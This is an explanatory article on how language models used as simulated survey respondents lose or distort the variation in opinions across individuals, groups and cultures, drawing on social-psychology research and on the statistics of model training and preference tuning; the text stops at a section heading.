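# How language models average out variation across social groups, cultures and identities

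## The warning that a language model gives an average

A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a user's question by continuing the text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made such programs familiar to the public, and psychologists, political scientists and market researchers soon began giving their questionnaires to models as well as to people. But people's opinions differ across social groups, cultures and individuals, and a model trained on the writing of millions may return only one of those opinions, or a blend of them. Researchers have since tried to establish whether models lose this variation and, if so, how much and what kind.

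In the June 2023 Axios article *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, the social psychologist Kurt Gray, then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, warned that AI systems risk becoming echo chambers, which reinforce dominant views while others drop out. "GPT gives you an average," Gray said of OpenAI's family of models, but social psychologists also care about "variability across groups, cultures, identities."

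In the same article, Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, said that models are supposed to represent the average across everyone but leave out fringe and minority opinions, especially those of people who are less vocal or stay off social media. Many languages are missing too. Gray's complaint was that an average can hide how far people disagree even when it includes everyone, while Grossmann was worried about people whose views are barely included. Gray added that nobody can inspect the calculation, since a model's output is human responses "somehow averaged in a very opaque way".

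### The study behind the remark

Gray was speaking as a co-author of a paper with a rather encouraging result. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, tested GPT-3.5, in a version named text-davinci-003, on short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They gave the model 16 scenarios as examples and then had it rate 464 others, which they took from five published papers and which ran from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. Human participants in the original studies had already rated the same acts. Across the 464 scenarios the model's ratings correlated 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers lie on a perfectly straight line. (Axios wrote this up as a 95% correlation, which invites the reading that 95% of the answers matched. A correlation is not a percentage of matches.)

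The model was less accurate where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. In the one set of scenarios where Dillion and colleagues had the data to check, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's stayed above 0.93 for every gender and age group. If the model's ratings track the averages of men and women equally well, then men and women must rank the scenarios in much the same order, so it remains unclear whether the model can reproduce their differences.

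The authors called their finding "just one anecdote" and thought perhaps its most important limit was that any given model can act as only a single participant. Training draws on many people, they wrote, but models tend to collapse the diversity of judgments into "a single modal opinion". They based this on *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models, including text-davinci-003 itself, on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On most questions, text-davinci-003 assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single option, even on subjects such as gun rights, where members of the same political party give a range of answers.

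Grossmann was cautious in the interview but had also just published a more hopeful paper. In *AI and the transformation of social science research*, Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) argued that future models might supply samples as diverse as the cultural products they learn from, and so more diverse than the easily recruited volunteers that much social science relies on. But to study the world as it is, they wrote, researchers would need access to models before developers adjust them toward the world that "should be".

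### How a model produces an answer

The disagreement depends partly on how these programs work. A model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare this to rolling an enormous die on which more likely words occupy more sides. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more random, and lowering it concentrates the draw on the most likely words. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and in principle those answers could vary as people's do. If 30% of the relevant human writing favours a view, the model might give that view in about 30% of its answers.

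Most people never use a model in this raw state. After the first stage of training, developers use alignment tuning to shift the model toward answers that people or other models rate highly. Lin (2024) explains in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that this usually starts with a curated set of instructions and good responses. Human evaluators then rank competing answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The procedure is meant to produce a helpful and accurate assistant, and no part of it requires the model to keep the proportions in which people hold different opinions.

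To get more than one voice from a model, researchers use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person or as a member of a named group. Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings: an earlier survey question whose answer reveals the group, a short self-description in free text, and a plain instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. The scenario and the questionnaire follow the persona. When researchers use the model's answers in place of human ones, the answers are called simulated respondents, or "silicon samples", the name Lisa Argyle and colleagues used when they proposed the method. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a more elaborate variant, the "digital twin", in which the researcher gives the model one real person's past survey answers or interview transcripts and asks it to predict what that person would say next.

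Lin rejects Dillion and colleagues' claim that a model can act as only one participant. Persona prompts let the same model answer as a teenager, a pensioner, an expert or a layperson, so Lin thinks it is a mistake to credit it with one mind and one perspective. Lin is right that one model can produce many answers, but a weaker form of the claim still holds. A hundred personas amount to a hundred participants only if their answers differ from each other roughly as people's do, and that has to be measured.

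### Why a correlation with averages is silent about spread

The 0.95 cannot settle the matter, for a reason that is visible in the formula. Write h for the average human rating of a scenario (its item mean) and m for the model's rating of it. The correlation is

r = covariance of h and m ÷ (standard deviation of h × standard deviation of m),

and all three quantities run across scenarios. An individual person's rating enters only through h. Suppose a hundred people rate an act on a scale from −4 to +4 and every one of them chooses 0. The item mean is 0. Now suppose fifty choose −4 and fifty choose +4. The item mean is still 0, r is exactly what it was, and a consensus has turned into a moral war.

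Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and recruited 374 American participants, about half of whom rated the original wordings. They also had four models rate the same wordings ten times each. The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at between .97 and .99 but varied far less. Human ratings of a man who stops his wife from leaving home or seeing others had a standard deviation of 1.65, while GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings had one of 0.04. For a person who always pays off debts before buying things, the figures were 1.46 and 0.14. For the execution of surrendering troops, they were 2.37 and zero, because the model returned −4 every time.

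The pattern holds for 29 of the 30 scenarios. In the exception, giving one's coat to someone in the cold, the model's standard deviation was 2.47, against 1.21 for people. Nine ratings of about 3.8 and a single −4 would produce that figure, so it looks more like the result of one stray rating than a range of opinion. Ten runs of one prompt, with no personas, are admittedly a poor match for a sample of people, but they show what a researcher gets from a model without taking special measures. Dillion and colleagues' remark about a single participant applies most directly in that situation.

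A high correlation can also hide errors in the averages, because r is unaffected by a uniform shift or stretch. If every model rating were half the human average minus one point, r would still be a perfect 1. Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work supplied some of the original scenarios, led a comparison of two models with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were again high, yet the models missed the human average by a clear margin on 52 of the 60. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of that difference arises because an average over hundreds of people can fall between the marks of a scale, but the models also gave identical scores to situations that people judged quite differently.

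The agreement also depends on the wording. When Schröder and colleagues changed a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners into one to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners, the human average fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all the reworded scenarios, the correlations between models and people dropped to between .46 and .64. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023), a reply to Dillion and colleagues. They argued that if a model gives a surprising answer to a new scenario, only a study with people can show whether anyone shares it.

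### The average answer and the commonest answer

Gray spoke of an average, while the paper that Gray co-wrote uses "modal opinion" in one sentence and "average human judgments" in the next. The mode is the most common answer, and the mean is the sum of all answers divided by their number. Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose 1 on a five-point scale and 40 choose 5. The mode is 1 and the mean is 2.6. A model that always answers 1 leaves out the 40% who chose 5. If it always answers 3, the point on the scale closest to the mean, it gives an answer that nobody chose. To reproduce the group, a model would have to answer 1 on about 60% of runs and 5 on the rest.

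The evidence suggests that text-davinci-003, the model in the original study, gives the most common answer rather than the average. Santurkar and colleagues built an exaggerated version of each political group's answers, giving nearly all the weight to the most popular option, and found that the model's answers were close to the exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was about 99%, which exaggerates Democrats' views and does not match the average American's. GPT-4o-mini's rating of −4 for the execution of surrendering troops also looks more like the most common answer than the average, since it is at the very end of the scale and the human average was −2.49. However, Schröder and colleagues do not report which rating was most common.

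Lin cautions that even a model with perfectly representative training data might not return the average of those data, because alignment tuning changes its answers and because it may repeat a passage that occurs often in its sources. The claim that "GPT gives you an average" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test for each question.

### Dividing variation within and between groups

Such tests need a measure of variation, and the usual one is the variance: the average squared distance of individual answers from the overall mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. When people belong to groups, the variance divides exactly into two parts:

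total variance = within-group variance + between-group variance.

The first part is the average of the variances inside the groups, weighted by group size. The second is the variance that would remain if every person gave their group's mean answer. Dividing the second part by the total variance gives the between-group share, the fraction of variation that group membership accounts for.

In an invented example, people in two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups average 45 and 55, each with a standard deviation of 20. Each group mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 50, so the between-group variance is 5² = 25, and the within-group variance is 20² = 400. Two imaginary models answer the same question with persona prompts for both groups.

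| | Group means | Standard deviation in each group | Within-group variance | Between-group variance | Total | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 and 55 | 20 | 400 | 25 | 425 | 6% |
| Model A | 50 and 50 | 8 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0% |
| Model B | 30 and 70 | 8 | 64 | 400 | 464 | 86% |

All three rows have the same overall mean, 50. A researcher who compared only item means, as in the 0.95 figure, would find no error in either model.

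Model A fits Gray's description. It keeps about 15% of the human variance, and its two groups are indistinguishable. Model B would pass a cruder check because its total variance of 464 is close to the human 425, but too much of that variance is between the groups and too little is within them. If the answers follow bell curves, a random member of the lower-scoring group scores above a random member of the other group more than one time in three among the people in this example, but only about once in 5,000 draws in Model B. Group membership therefore predicts scores only weakly among the people but almost completely in Model B.

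"Erasing variation" can therefore mean several things. Both models show flattening, which is the loss of variance within each group, so that all its members sound alike. Model A also erases the difference between the groups. Model B exaggerates that difference by treating group membership as more predictive of answers than it is among people. This error is called over-determination. The same arithmetic applies if the groups are countries or religions.

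Recent studies of real models have found both patterns. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some responses as nearly universal, which is close to Model B. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models shrink group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others. Assigning every group the survey's overall average was more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups.

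This result is strange given Gray's warning, because an average would have been an improvement. The invented example shows how this can happen. Giving both groups a 50 misses each true mean by 5 points, while Model B misses each by 15. A model that only shrinks real differences toward the correct overall mean can never do worse than the average, so the models in Ratto's study must also have exaggerated differences, assigned them to the wrong groups or misplaced the overall level. Ratto does report that they rarely got right which groups differ most.

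The variance can also miss the fringe opinions Grossmann mentions. Suppose 1% of the people in the example hold a view 45 points away from the mean. They contribute about 20 to a total variance of 425, less than 5%, so a model could omit them entirely with little effect on its variance. The variance also doesn't show how opinions are distributed. A population split into two camps, half at 30 and half at 70, has a variance of 400. So does a population that forms a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, even though most of its members are near the middle.

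## Why social psychologists study variation

Gray assumes that differences between people are worth keeping, but many psychologists treat them as a nuisance. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described the split in a 1957 address, "The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology". Experimental psychologists gave people different treatments, compared the average results and regarded the remaining differences between individuals as error. Correlational psychologists studied existing differences, such as those in intelligence, without intervening. Cronbach wanted the two camps to combine their methods and find out which treatments suit which people.

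The experimenters' attitude follows from their arithmetic. Suppose that n people receive a treatment and another n do not. To judge whether the two averages differ by more than chance would produce, a researcher can calculate

t = (treated average − untreated average) ÷ √(2s² ÷ n),

where s² is the within-group variance. A larger t is stronger evidence of an effect. Individual differences enter only through s², and the more people vary, the harder an effect is to detect. An experimenter therefore has good reason to recruit similar people and treat them identically. Niall Bolger, a social psychologist at Columbia University, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All* that handbooks of experimental psychology have almost nothing on individual differences in effects and "treat them as noise".

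This approach is useful because nobody can observe how a treated person would have behaved without the treatment. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, so the difference between their averages estimates the average effect, and the experimenter needs to know nothing else about the individuals. But Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* that psychologists usually want to know how answers vary across participants, because that shows how robust a phenomenon is.

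### Generalizing from a narrow sample

An average describes the people who took part, and in psychology those people have mostly come from a small part of the world. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called them WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of the American samples were made up entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

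Whether this matters depends on how much people elsewhere differ. One of the review's main examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a stranger part of a sum of real money. If the stranger, called the responder, accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In industrialized populations, where most players have been students, proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders often reject offers below about 30%.

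Economists took this as evidence of a universal human sense of fairness until researchers in two linked projects ran the ultimatum game and related experiments in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest societies, proposers made low offers and responders did not reject them. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza foragers of Tanzania or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Americans were consistently near one end of the range, though the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made higher offers in the ultimatum game.

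The narrow sample had already influenced theory. In 2000, Martin Nowak and two colleagues built an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game. It did not match the students' behaviour, so they added reputation, which made it fit. Henrich and colleagues remark that Tsimane modellers with only Tsimane data would have seen no need to add reputation.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychology recruits too narrowly but doubt that the games reveal deep psychological differences. People in different places may interpret the situation differently. An anonymous offer of money might look like a gift to one player and the start of an obligation to another. This is a serious objection to conclusions about people's sense of fairness. It is a weaker defence of using the student average to predict behaviour, because the Tsimane behave differently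 whichever explanation is right.

Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share a great deal of psychology. They accept generalizing from one population if there is good evidence that populations vary little on what is being studied, or if the sample comes from near the middle of the human range. Researchers can't tell whether either condition holds unless someone has already measured the variation.

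### Differences within countries and between them

Despite the differences between countries in the games, the evidence on values counts against the idea that each country has its own psychology. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys that each measured values differently. The surveys covered students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries and representative samples from 62 countries, with about 169,000 respondents in all. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within countries and to differ between them. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture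 determines values.

In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated the between-group share for 243 World Values Survey questions, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. On average, country accounted for 9% of the variation in views of science and technology, 26% for religion and 31% for sexuality. In every domain, views varied more within countries than between them. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because careless answers and misread questions add to the variation within countries.

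National averages can differ noticeably even when country accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose two countries of equal size have answers that follow bell curves with the same spread. If country accounts for 10% of the variance, the two averages are two-thirds of a standard deviation apart, which most psychologists would call a substantial gap. A random person from the lower-scoring country still scores above a random person from the other nearly one time in three. If country accounts for 31%, the highest of the domain averages above, this happens about one time in six. Countries can therefore differ on average even when nationality is a poor predictor of an individual's answers.

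The balance between variation within countries and variation between them may also change over time. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, mass education and the internet have made countries more alike while making the people inside them more varied, and that Fischer and Schwartz would probably not have found the same result some decades earlier. The evidence that countries have become more alike is mixed. Palikot and colleagues cite research showing that values of tolerance and self-expression have moved further apart worldwide, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries have become more similar.

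### How much difference a culture permits

Cultures also differ in how much they tolerate departures from norms. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand and colleagues called a culture tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for deviance, and loose if it has weak norms and more tolerance. They surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." They also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, including arguing, singing and kissing, would be in 15 settings, such as a library, a funeral and a party.

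Tightness scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1 and Japan at 8.6. In tighter nations, people considered fewer kinds of behaviour acceptable across everyday settings (r = 0.55). Adjusted for national wealth, tightness also correlated with a denser population in the year 1500 (r = 0.77), more territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (r = 0.41) and keeping the death penalty (r = 0.60). Gelfand and colleagues suggest that societies under threat need strict norms to coordinate. The correlations cannot establish this, since strict norms may also shape institutions, and each correlation covers at most 33 nations. The samples were also unrepresentative, with about 200 people per nation, often from a single city, and half of all participants were students.

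These scores are national averages of answers about how much people are allowed to differ. Two countries could have the same average opinion of public singing even if only one of them punishes it. People from the same country disagreed a good deal even about how tight their country is. Nation accounted for about 13% of the variance in those answers and 31% in the ratings of everyday settings.

### Effects that depend on the person and the place

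People vary in what they think and do, and also in how they respond when something changes. Cronbach wanted experimenters to study this second kind of variation. In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that neglecting it explains why many psychology findings fail to replicate.

One of their main cases is Opower, a company that told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. The economist Hunt Allcott first analysed 17 field experiments with about 600,000 households and found that the messages cut energy use by an average of 2%. When the programme reached 8 million more households, the average effect was markedly smaller. The first analysis covered so many households that its result was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the first communities to join were richer and keener on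 conservation, and their larger homes offered easy savings, such as turning down a heated swimming pool. The first average was therefore roughly right for those communities but too high for the later ones.

Allcott could work this out because data on the communities happened to be available, which is unusual. In a review of 154 studies of "nudges" (attempts to change behaviour without compulsion or large payments), 98% of the studies used whatever participants were convenient, and only 18% gave even minimal information about characteristics that might alter the effect.

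Yeager's team planned for such differences in the National Study of Learning Mindsets. They drew a random sample of American public high schools and gave students a short online lesson teaching that intelligence can develop. The lesson improved the grades of lower-achieving students, but only in schools where other students' norms supported the message. It did not reduce course failures in high-achieving schools, probably because those schools already had the means to prevent them. Differences like these can also be unfair. Bryan and colleagues note that campaigns to raise voter turnout have on average worked better for majority groups than for minorities, which has widened an existing gap in turnout.

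However, searches for such differences have a poor record. In a 2025 critique described in the Association for Psychological Science article, Paul von Hippel and Brendan Schuetze say they think the search may so far have made psychology's replication problems worse. In four large replication projects, about half of the average effects held up, but only one in five of the findings that an effect depended on something else did. A review of clinical trials counted 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup. Other researchers had tried to replicate five of them, and all five attempts failed. This is partly because estimates for small subgroups vary by chance even if everybody responds identically. Cronbach raised a similar worry in 1975, when he compared the pursuit of ever more complicated interactions to a hall of mirrors.

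These failures are good reason to distrust subgroup claims that researchers found by searching their data afterwards. They are weaker reason to assume that everyone responds alike, because a study too small to detect a difference reliably can't rule one out. The mindset study is more persuasive than most because its researchers registered the analysis in advance and deliberately recruited extra schools where they expected the lesson to have little effect.

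### Seeing other groups as all alike

People tend to underestimate variation in groups they don't belong to. In 1980 George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a young man making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with others. They told the viewers which university he attended and asked how many students there would make the same choice. Viewers generalized more readily from the man to other students at his university when it was not their own.

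People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call the outgroup homogeneity effect. Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) count more than 200 studies of perceived variability, or how much people think the members of a group differ. Guinote and colleagues (2002) describe the effect as "consistent, although not universal". It is small on average, and stronger for real, lasting groups than for groups experimenters invent. It can reverse in small minorities, whose members may see their own group as more uniform.

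The in-group heterogeneity effect can arise without prejudice. In *An Information Sampling Explanation for the In-Group Heterogeneity Effect*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2020) point out that people usually meet more members of their own group than of others. Their computer simulations show that this difference alone can produce the effect, even if people process what they see rationally. In a simple version of the argument, someone meets n random members of a group and estimates its variance as their average squared distance from the sample mean. This estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is half for two members and 95% for twenty.

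Some of the perceived difference in variability may also be accurate. Guinote and colleagues had high-power and low-power groups interact and judge each other. Outsiders, some of whom did not know which group had the power, then rated the groups. The results suggest that members of powerful groups do vary more in their behavior. A low-status group may therefore look uniform partly because its members have less freedom to differ.

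The impression that a group's members are all alike makes stereotyping easier, whatever its origin. If they are all alike, one member's bad behaviour is evidence about the whole group, and the group's reputation is evidence about each new member. People who believe that the group varies widely have reason to resist both inferences. Social psychologists therefore have a practical reason to report the spread within a group as well as its average. For the same reason, a source that portrays some groups as more uniform than they are could do harm even if it gets every average right.

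### How a minority can change a majority

The people furthest from a group's average sometimes shift it. Early research on social influence concentrated on how majorities make individuals conform. In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux tested whether a minority could influence a majority. They put four ordinary participants in a group with two confederates, who were secretly working for the experimenters, and asked everyone to name the colour of 36 blue slides. In some groups the confederates called every slide green, while in others they said green 24 times and blue 12 times.

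The teaching summary *Moscovici et al. (1969)* reports that participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates were consistent and 1.25% when they were not. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, adds that 32% of participants facing a consistent minority said green at least once, compared with 8% facing an inconsistent one and less than 1% where there were no confederates. The effect is modest, since about two-thirds of participants facing a consistent minority never said green, even though two people out of six is a fairly large minority.

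Public answers may understate the influence, though. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, recall that participants later sorted blue-green discs alone, in what they took to be a separate experiment. Those who had faced the consistent minority called some discs green that people usually see as closer to blue, and this shift was more common among participants who had not given way in public. These participants may have adopted the word "green" without seeing the colours differently. To test this, Moscovici and Personnaz showed 46 women a blue slide and asked what colour afterimage they saw when it disappeared. The afterimage of blue is yellow-orange, and that of green is red-purple. The women's reports shifted towards red-purple when a confederate called the slide green and 18.2% of people supposedly agreed, but not when the figure was 81.8%. Each of these conditions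 had only 18 women, so Moscovici and Personnaz were right to call the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that majority and minority influence follow the same rule. Impact depends on the product of the strength of the people exerting it (their status or expertise, for example), their immediacy, or closeness, and their number. A minority has fewer people but may make up for it through strength and immediacy.

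An average doesn't show whether a minority is consistent. In a group of six, a third of the answers will be "green" if two people always say it, or if all six say it a third of the time. There is a consistent minority only in the first case, and consistency accounted for most of the effect in the 1969 experiment.

### When an average is enough

An average is enough to answer some questions. An electricity company can calculate how much energy its customers saved in total by multiplying the average saving by the number of households, without knowing which households saved. If random assignment produces an average difference that chance cannot explain, the treatment must have affected at least some people. But an average effect of zero does not show that a treatment affected nobody, because it may have helped half the participants and harmed the other half equally.

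An average is not enough to predict what will happen in a different population, as Opower's experience shows, or to find out who gains and who loses. It also can't show whether a group agrees or is split, and it is a poor guide to any one person. In a survey of more than 830 laypeople and social psychologists, described by the Association for Psychological Science, Ryan McManus and colleagues found that social psychologists, like laypeople, typically assume a group result holds for most of the participants. They also found published results that held for only a small subset of participants.

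Suppose a lesson raises test scores by 2 points on average, and its effects on individuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The lesson would then lower the scores of about 31% of students. To detect these students, Bolger recommends testing the same people repeatedly under each condition and estimating the spread of the effect as well as its mean. Bolger thinks few experimenters do this, partly because they could then no longer talk about "the one effect".

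## How training and sampling narrow a model's answers

Suppose 60% of people give one answer to a question, 30% a second and 10% a third. A model could lose this variation while learning to predict text, during alignment tuning, or when the program samples each answer. Researchers have blamed all three stages for narrow answers, but the usual argument for blaming the first stage is mistaken.

### Learning to predict text

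In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) trace flattening to the way models learn. Training uses a penalty called cross-entropy loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. They argue that this loss rewards models for producing the more likely text and so erases differences within groups, such as those between Black and white women. They expect newer models to have the same problem as long as developers use such losses. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, similarly writes that next-word prediction treats rare patterns as noise.

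Simple arithmetic can test this claim. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of people who give each answer, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The average loss is

cross-entropy = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃),

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that predicts 60/30/10 has an average loss of 0.90 nats. A model that exaggerates the majority and predicts 90/5/5 does better whenever the majority answer comes up, but it does so much worse the other 40% of the time that its average loss is 1.26. If it gave the minority answers no probability at all, its loss would be infinite.

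Predicting 60/30/10 gives the lowest possible loss here, and whatever the true proportions are, predicting them minimizes the loss. The difference between a model's loss and this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers, where p is an answer's true probability and q is the model's. It is zero only if the two are equal for every answer. This loss therefore pushes a model toward the proportions in its training text, including those of rare answers.

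The argument would hold for some other ways of scoring a model. If a model earned a point for each correct guess, it should always give the majority answer, which would be right 60% of the time. Drawing answers in the proportions 60/30/10 would be right only 46% of the time. If the answers were numbers and the penalty were the squared distance from the truth, the best single guess would be the mean. Cross-entropy differs from both because it scores all the probabilities rather than a single guess.

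Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For answers split 60/30/10 it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and for 90/5/5 it is about 0.82. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they prove that the gap between a model's collision probability and people's is at most the square root of the KL divergence. Real training stops short of the minimum loss, but a model that gets close to it must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety.

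A model further from the minimum can be too narrow or too varied. Random errors tend to narrow it. Suppose people split 50/50 on a question, and one training run produces a model that predicts 60/40 while another produces one that predicts 40/60. Their predictions average to 50/50, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic errors can make a model either narrower or more varied, and some of the small models that Skobelev and colleagues trained from scratch on very little data were too varied.

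Skobelev and colleagues also tested cross-entropy loss on human opinions. Four small, alignment-tuned models answered questions from three large surveys as members of demographic groups. For three of the models, the typical collision probability (the chance that two random answers match) was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human one. The researchers then trained all four models on real survey answers with this loss. Beyond about 3,000 answers, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. If the loss inherently erased variety, this training should have made the narrow models even narrower. The fourth model did become much narrower at first, so a little training can reduce variety. A model can match the human collision probability and still get the opinions wrong, because answers split 60/30/10 and 10/30/60 have the same collision probability.

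The first stage can still lose variety, because the proportions of answers in the training text may differ from those among people. If supporters of the majority answer each write twice as much as other people, a 60/30/10 split among people becomes about 75/19/6 in the text, and a model that learns perfectly will learn the second split. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet and that some cultures rely more on oral traditions than written ones.

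They also point out that writers rarely state their identity. Text that mentions blind people may come from a blind writer or from a sighted person writing about them, and a model asked to answer as a blind person draws on both. This argument is much stronger than the one about the loss because it applies even to a model that reproduces its training text exactly.

### Learning from example answers

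Alignment tuning usually begins by training the model to predict example answers to users' requests. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied how this step and the later ones affect the variety of a model's answers. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They had each version give 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from summarizing news to discussing contested topics, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

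Most of the loss came early. The "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, lost 62% of the original model's diversity when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The developers then built the "Instruct" version by training this model on examples from a wider range of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost diversity. Both steps trained the model to predict example answers, and its diversity rose or fell with the range of sources. We would expect this from the mathematics of cross-entropy, though the two sets of examples also differed in other ways.

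In the next step, the models learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. This removed another 23% of the original diversity from Instruct but only 4% from Think, probably because Think had little diversity left to lose. After a final round of reinforcement learning, in which a model gains or loses reward for its answers, Think had 38% of the original diversity and Instruct 34%. Versions that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

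Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. Opinions cannot be sorted into correct and incorrect. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, the diversity of Think's answers fell by 78%, yet they still often contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or mere inconsistency.

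### Learning from preferences

When people or models compare answers, developers can summarize their choices as a reward, a number r(y) for how good each answer y is. Tuning then looks for probabilities that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old model. A number called β sets how heavily a move away counts against the new model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced a popular tuning method, uses the known solution to this problem:

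new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y) ÷ β),

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the majority answer in the opening example gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and β is 0.5. The majority's 60 grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, to 443, while the others stay at 30 and 10. Rescaled to add up to 100, the split changes from 60/30/10 to about 92/6/2. The majority answer goes from twice as likely as the second to about 15 times as likely.

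The same formula can increase variety. If only the third answer earned the reward of 1, the result would be about 37/18/45, which is more varied than the original. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why tuning usually narrows the answers instead. When β is small, small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by about 22,000. If two answers earn equal rewards, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so the rarer one stays rarer however good it is. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the collapsed distribution is the optimum of this objective, and that a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

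A single reward also hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 65% of raters prefer the majority answer and 35% prefer the second one. The standard statistical model turns this split into a reward advantage of ln(65 ÷ 35), or 0.62, whether the raters were all slightly unsure or firmly divided into two camps. With β at 0.1, training makes the majority answer go from twice as likely as the second to almost a thousand times as likely.

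These figures describe the ideal end point of tuning, which real training may not reach. Olmo 3's last round of reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the old model, yet it changed diversity by only about 5% of the original level on average, raising it in Think and lowering it in Instruct. The formula explains why tuning tends to narrow a model's answers, but it can't predict how much a particular model's answers will narrow.

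### Why raters favour typical text

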